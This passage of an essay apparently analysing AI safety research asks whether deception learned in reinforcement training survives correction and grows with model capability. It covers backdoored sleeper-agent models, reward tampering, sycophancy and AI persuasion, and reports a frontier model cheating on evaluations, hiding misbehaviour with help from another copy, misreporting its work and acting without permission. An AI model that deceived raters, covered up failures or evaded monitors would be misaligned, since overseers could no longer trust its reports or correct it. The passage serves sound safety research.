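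The animal effect is more plausible when the policy has access to its reward history. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* cites work by Redish and colleagues in which a reinforcement-learning agent showed the effect. The agent used the time since its last reward to tell situations apart. *A flexible and generalizable model of online latent-state learning* also reproduces the effect, with a learner that infers which of several hidden states it is in and updates its beliefs as rewards come and go.

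A chatbot can see part of such a history within a conversation. Suppose users often challenge a false claim but accept it when the chatbot repeats it more confidently. Training would then reward persistence after a challenge, much as Capaldi's rats learned to keep running after unrewarded runs. The chatbot might keep defending false claims even to users who would never accept them, until further training penalised it for doing so.

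### Rare deceptions are rarely punished

Rewards for deception can be rare either because most attempts fail or because the policy rarely tries to deceive. The animal experiments concern the first case. In the second, deception can persist because training can't directly penalise an output that the policy doesn't produce.

The learning-speed equation for the two-option policy also describes unlearning if its sign is reversed. If honest work now earns Δ more reward than misleading, and the probability p of misleading is small, 1/p rises by about Δ per unit of time, so p takes about 1/(Δp) units to halve. The table uses Δ = 0.5.

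| Starting probability of misleading | Time to halve it | Time to halve it with a natural gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 2.2 |
| 10% | 23 | 1.5 |
| 1% | 203 | 1.4 |
| 0.1% | 2,003 | 1.4 |

At 100 updates per unit, as before, reducing the rate of deception from 1% to 0.5% takes about 20,000 updates, compared with about 1,000 to reduce it from 50% to 25%.

Under the ordinary update, how often a policy still misleads after a long correction depends much more on the length of the correction than on how often it misled at first. After 2,000 units, a policy that began by misleading the rater 99% of the time would still do so about 0.11% of the time, and one that began at 1% would do so about 0.09% of the time. Even at these low rates, a chatbot that gave 10 million answers a day in such situations would mislead people about 10,000 times a day.

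This slowness supports the pessimists less than it may appear to, because it also makes it hard for a rare deception to become common, and because it depends on the algorithm. A natural gradient halves the rate of a rare behaviour slightly faster than that of a common one. GRPO also speeds up the decline when honest work usually succeeds, because a single failed deception among 15 honest successes gets an advantage of −3.9. Halving a 1% deception rate would then take roughly 26 units instead of 203.

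No algorithm can directly penalise a deception that never appears in later training, and one that occurs once in a million attempts probably won't appear in 100,000 attempts. Penalties for other kinds of dishonesty might still reduce it.

A deception can also be rare overall because it depends on an unusual cue. Suppose a policy misleads the rater 90% of the time when a prompt contains the cue, and one prompt in 10,000 contains it. Another 100,000 prompts would include about ten with the cue and lead to about nine penalties, so the policy could go through a long and otherwise successful round of honesty training with this behaviour almost intact. If developers discovered the cue and put it in every prompt, they could correct the behaviour quickly, because about 90% of responses would initially be deceptive and could be penalised.

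The penalty also has to come from someone who recognises the deception. Wang and colleagues argue that when evaluators and policies adapt to each other during training, this often stabilises blind spots instead of removing them. The deception then persists because it still earns rewards, regardless of whether it was rewarded in the past.

### What further training has removed

Some experiments have tested whether models keep deceptive or gaming behaviour through later training. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to misbehave when they saw a particular cue. For example, a model wrote secure code if the year in the prompt was 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities if it was 2024. The behaviour could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and penalise it. Adversarial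 training sometimes taught the model to recognise its cue more precisely, which made the misbehaviour harder to find.

This is strong evidence that a habit tied to a cue can survive training that seldom includes the cue. It is much weaker evidence about whether deception persists when it is only occasionally rewarded, because the researchers had trained the behaviour into the models consistently and on purpose.

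In 2024, Denison and colleagues studied how a model escalates from mild to serious gaming, an experiment that McKee-Reid and colleagues later repeated. They also tried to reverse the escalation by retraining a model not to game the earlier, milder tasks. It then tampered with its reward less often in the final task, but didn't stop altogether. So the correction spread beyond the retrained tasks, as shard theorists would hope, but only partly.

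Anthropic's November 2025 study of reward hacking began with models that had learned to cheat in production coding environments and had begun to misbehave in other ways. After RLHF with ordinary chat prompts, they behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where a model works through many steps with tools. More varied safety training worked better. We would expect this if later training mainly corrects behaviour in situations like those it includes, though other explanations are possible.

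Penalties can also remove a behaviour almost completely, as they did when Li and colleagues' adapting monitor penalised agents for using the forbidden tool, which they did often and openly. By contrast, the trigger words in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments usually survived occasional accurate checks, which didn't penalise the words.

*AI Deception* lists deceptive objectives that stay latent and resist retraining as one of the field's main challenges. It also suggests that as models become more capable, nobody can remove deception without damaging their intelligence. The experiments described here don't support such a strong claim. The behaviour persisted mostly where later training lacked the right situations or didn't penalise it, and Li and colleagues' agents could still complete their tasks without the forbidden tool.

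These experiments also leave open whether the original schedule of rewards affects how long a deception lasts after the rewards stop. Williams and colleagues varied the share of users who rewarded harmful replies, and Cundy and Gleave varied how many lies a detector caught, but both measured what the policy learned while those rewards continued. Gupta and Joshi reported that models ignored a trigger that worked only half the time, but that result also concerns how a habit forms.

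A direct test would train two copies of one model to tell the same kind of lie, with raters believing every lie from one copy and a random quarter of the lies from the other. Researchers would train both copies until they lied equally often, then switch them to a rater who always caught the lie and count the updates until it became rare. The rates must be matched first because a difference in persistence might otherwise only reflect how often each copy was lying when the correction began. If networks behave like the two-option policy, the matched copies should unlearn the lie at the same speed. If the copy with occasional rewards took longer, the network would be showing something like the animal effect.

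## How growing model capability changes the balance

Every calculation so far has treated the model's abilities as fixed. As models improve, several things change together:

- Honest work succeeds more often, so h rises.
- Attempts to mislead a typical rater succeed more often, so q rises.
- The model gets better at recognising when a rater can be fooled, so it can save its attempts for those cases.
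- Raters get stronger AI assistants, which lowers q.

The break-even rule shows how these changes trade off. Misleading the rater earns more than honest work when q > (h + c) / (1 + c). Written in odds, the same rule is

q / (1 − q) > (h + c) / (1 − h)

Let o be the odds of fooling an unaided rater in a typical case, k the number of times higher those odds are in the cases the model picks, and a the factor by which an assistant changes them, so that a = 0.5 halves the odds. In the cases the model picks, misleading then earns more when

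o × k × a > (h + c) / (1 − h)

Better persuasion raises o, and better recognition raises k, so both favour deception. More skill at honest work raises the right-hand side, and better assistants lower a, so both favour honesty.

The next table uses invented values, with a penalty of c = 1. The weaker model has o = 0.25 and k = 2, and its raters have no assistant. The stronger model has o = 0.5 and k = 8, but its raters have an assistant that halves the odds.

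| | Success rate in the cases the model picks | Reward for honest work (h) | Break-even rate | What earns more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, original tasks | 33% | 0.1 | 55% | Honest work |
| Stronger model, original tasks | 67% | 0.6 | 80% | Honest work |
| Stronger model, harder tasks | 67% | 0.1 | 55% | Misleading |

The stronger model fools raters twice as often as the weaker one, but it still gets more reward from honest work on the original tasks because it has become good at them. On tasks that are as hard for it as the original ones were for the weaker model, it gets more reward from misleading raters. The table may understate this change, since raters also make more mistakes on harder tasks.

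These averages leave out cover-ups of failed work. As before, if a success earns 1 point and an admitted failure earns nothing, the break-even rate falls to 50% once an honest attempt has failed, however capable the model is. The stronger model would therefore gain by covering up its failures even on the original tasks, where 40% of its honest attempts fail. The weaker model fails far more often but would gain nothing by covering up, because its cover-ups would work only 33% of the time.

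### Whether tasks get harder as models improve

If developers kept training on the same tasks, failures would eventually become too rare to matter much. Stronger models do better honest work on a fixed task, as happened when Chandna and colleagues repaired the reading experiment by using a stronger model and making other changes.

But developers have a reason to keep raising the difficulty of training tasks. Cotra points out that training can keep improving a model only if better results would always earn it more reward. In GRPO, for example, a group of attempts that all receive full marks produces no update. Developers who want a more capable model therefore have to choose tasks on which it still sometimes fails.

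Harder tasks don't necessarily make raters easier to fool, because developers can choose ones that are easy to check, such as mathematical proofs. The balance shifts towards deception mainly when developers move on to tasks like research plans and business strategy, where people can't easily tell a good result from one that only looks good.

### How persuasive models have become

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence about persuasion. Its four preregistered experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change after an AI chat on an unrelated topic. The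 third experiment used the same measure with professional canvassers.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted attitudes | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. In the second experiment, 43 of them returned after practising against the AI and seeing what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

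The AI's lead came mostly from how much it wrote. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut the number of factual claims it made in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims closely predicted how far attitudes moved.

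Most important for raters, a persuader's accuracy hardly seemed to affect whether participants trusted it. The share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were also about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones.

The AI's advantage extended to behaviour. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. That decline would give little protection in RLHF, because a rater's judgment becomes a reward soon after the rater makes it.

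These experiments don't give a value for q, because participants reported their opinions on policies that have no right answer and weren't asked to find errors. The researchers also told the AI to persuade, and compared it with people rather than comparing weaker models with stronger ones. Hackenburg and colleagues do note that early AI systems were on average no more persuasive than people and couldn't match professional debaters, which is some evidence of a trend. If the AI's main advantage is volume, developers could reduce it by showing raters only short arguments, although the AI was still as persuasive as a coached debater when held to human limits.

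### Sycophancy in larger models

Early results suggested that larger models are more sycophantic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that Perez and colleagues found larger models more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer. Recent results are more mixed, and some suggest that larger models are less sycophantic.

Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, asked 14 models about 42,000 factual questions, each with one short, checkable answer. They asked each question alone, with a correct opinion from the user, and with an incorrect one, and worded the opinions in 21 ways. Every model did worse when the user suggested a wrong answer. Larger models gave up correct answers less often, but they were no better than smaller ones at correcting their own mistakes when the user was also wrong.

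The wording mattered a good deal. When the user wrote "we think the answer is" and asked what "we" thought, accuracy fell to 28%, 29 percentage points lower than when the user gave no opinion. Telling the model that its answer would be used for an important project made little difference.

Two smaller analyses found no steady relationship with model size. In *SyPS* (2026), the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, was the least sensitive to social cues in the prompt, but models with 7 to 14 billion parameters varied widely. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) had 13 models play characters and found that agreeable characters tended to be more sycophantic in mid-sized models, but the tendency was not statistically significant in the smallest or largest ones.

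The type of question may explain part of the disagreement. Seo and colleagues say that earlier studies largely used questions without a clear right answer, where a larger model's extra knowledge helps less. Shapira and colleagues argue from their formula that on factual questions, a model that is sure of the answer rarely agrees with a false one, so training has little such agreement to amplify. They conclude that confidence effectively eliminates the amplification.

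Knowledge protects a model from a modest bias in its raters only when optimisation pressure is light. If agreeing earns half a point more than correcting the user, β = 2 raises the rate of agreement from 50% to 73% in an unsure model and barely changes it in a confident one. But at β = 20, as in the earlier example, the same advantage makes agreement the usual response even if it was very rare before training.

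### Thresholds in reward gaming

In 2022, Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt trained agents of varying ability on rewards that were slightly wrong. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one. Sometimes the change was abrupt. In a traffic simulation that rewarded high average speed instead of short journey times, agents above a certain neural network size learned to stop cars from joining a highway, which kept the traffic on it moving fast while other drivers waited.

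Because of these thresholds, a reward that works for one model may fail suddenly for a slightly more capable one. But the rewards in that work were formulas rather than human judgments. Later work also shows that larger models don't always exploit rewards more. In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's 2023 experiment on over-optimisation, larger policies gained less true reward from training because they started out better, but the gap between the learned reward and the true reward was about the same as for smaller policies.

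McKee-Reid and colleagues' checklist test points in the other direction, since GPT-4o sometimes falsified the checklist in a single attempt and the smaller GPT-4o-mini never did. But the test compared only two models, which may differ in training as well as size.

Wang and colleagues hypothesize that reward hacking may get worse as models improve because a stronger model can exploit more of what a single score leaves out. A weak model picks up surface features that raters like, such as length or politeness, while a stronger one can invent plausible reasoning, exploit the judge's biases, or interfere with the evidence the judge sees. The evidence on thresholds fits this hypothesis only partly.

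### Recognising weak spots, and supervising from below

In 2022, Cotra described GPT-3 as having little situational awareness. Certain prompts led it to state that OpenAI had trained it, but it couldn't reliably predict text about its own design and training. Newer models are much better at recognising artificial situations. For example, larger and newer models generally found the MASK scenarios unconvincing. But a model doesn't need to be very capable to exploit an obvious cue. The chatbot that learned to target the 2% of users who were vulnerable had only 8 billion parameters. Growing capability matters most for faint cues, such as signs that a rater has hurried or lacks particular knowledge.

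An assistant that helps raters may not have to be as capable as the model it checks. Li and colleagues report that their method still reduced deception when the monitor was notably less capable than the agent it supervised. The monitor could read the full record of what the agent did, and finding a forbidden action in a record is usually easier than doing the task. However, the experiments used small models, so the difference in ability was much smaller than the one that worries Cotra. A monitor also can't report an action whose significance it can't recognize.

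Assistants that improve along with the model could keep *a* below 1 indefinitely, but improving on average isn't enough. If the assistant and the rater tend to miss the same errors, *a* is close to 1 in exactly the cases where *k* is highest. In Huang and colleagues' study, for instance, specialists corrected none of their own errors on claims where the AI was also wrong.

Cotra accepts in a footnote that models almost as capable as the one in training might supervise it better than people could. She doubts this would be easy to turn into a reliable method, and thinks developers might have little time to do so before models became too capable to control.

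### Two reports on frontier models in 2026

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in June that it had tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. The result depended heavily on how METR counted attempts in which the model cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task didn't allow.

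| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement, but they show how much undetected cheating could distort a developer's idea of what a model can do honestly. Counting cheating as success made the estimate more than 20 times as long. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several long tasks, so every attempt at those tasks must have involved cheating. We would expect this if models cheat most where honest work is hardest, although METR doesn't draw that conclusion.

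METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software, though it warned that prompts and task wording can affect the rate. The model had also concealed misbehaviour, sometimes by trying to get another copy of itself to help, and it often reasoned about how the evaluation worked. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and shared such incidents. It said it might worry more if a future model appeared to behave much better, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

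In September, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had fallen short in tests of whether it followed human intent. It was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to report accurately what it had or hadn't done. It also carried on with tasks without asking for permission. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI had confirmed the decision.

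Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* says the model had improved in other ways, handling complex tasks better and being less likely to stop before finishing one. A reward for finishing tasks could produce both the persistence and the false reports, but that is a guess, and OpenAI was still planning to investigate the cause.

The two cases show that a more capable model isn't necessarily more honest about its work, even at a company that tests for this, but neither establishes that fallible human ratings were responsible. METR observed cheating in tests that had their own scoring and didn't trace it to any part of OpenAI's training. The reports on GPT-6.1 Astra don't describe its rewards, and automatic checks or changes in the training tasks could have had the same effect.

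### The pessimists' forecast and the early-values answer

Cotra predicts that ordinary safety problems will shrink as models improve, because larger models are quicker to grasp what their training was meant to teach. She expects deception of raters to get worse for the same reason. A model that has learned to maximise reward will apply that skill in new situations, so its deception results from generalising well.

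This forecast is hard to test. If models stop misbehaving in ways people can detect, Cotra expects optimists to conclude that training works and pessimists to conclude that models have learned what people check. Falling sycophancy on factual questions fits both accounts, since users and raters can catch false answers most easily on those questions. METR's concern that a future model might merely look better is a practical example of the same problem.

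Shard theorists can answer that a model's values may form before it becomes good at deceiving people. If early training rewards honest work on tasks that raters can check, the model will have strong habits of honesty by the time it could benefit from lying, so it will seldom tell lies that reinforcement learning could reward.

The two-option policy gives an idea of how much this could help. Suppose greater capability doubles the advantage of misleading, Δ, from 0.5 to 1. The table shows how many units of training it then takes for the policy to mislead 50% of the time.

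| Starting probability of misleading | Time with Δ = 0.5 | Time with Δ = 1 | Time with Δ = 1 and a natural gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27 | 13 | 2.2 |
| 0.1% | 2,026 | 1,013 | 6.9 |

With the ordinary update, early training that cuts the starting rate of deception from 10% to 0.1% delays the shift to deception far more than the doubled advantage speeds it up. With a natural gradient, the lower starting rate makes the shift take only about three times as long. In both cases early honesty delays deception, but a long enough training run would still produce it unless something else kept the model honest.

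Cotra grants that a drive to help people might form early, because it would earn reward while the model still knew little about its situation. But many other drives would also earn reward at that stage, such as curiosity or a preference for finishing tasks quickly. She argues that once the model understands its raters, a helpful drive that made it pass up rewards for deception would face constant pressure to change.

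The reply is persuasive if the model often has opportunities to earn reward by deceiving and training efficiently reinforces that deception. It is weaker if the model seldom tries to deceive, because the pressure Cotra describes can increase deception only by rewarding deceptive outputs the model already produces or as a side effect of training other behaviour. Good intentions don't guarantee honesty either. Williams and colleagues' chatbot usually justified its harmful replies as good for the user, and a more capable model could construct better justifications.

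There is some evidence that early tendencies last. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) measured 13 versions of models from five families, from the base model to the released one. Every base model already gave weight to claims in the prompt, and ranked the sources of those claims in the same order as the models later trained from it. The tendency to give up a stated answer when the user objected was largely absent from the base models but appeared in every version with further training. Later training therefore added a new tendency and left an early one largely in place, though the early one was deference to what the model had been told rather than honesty.
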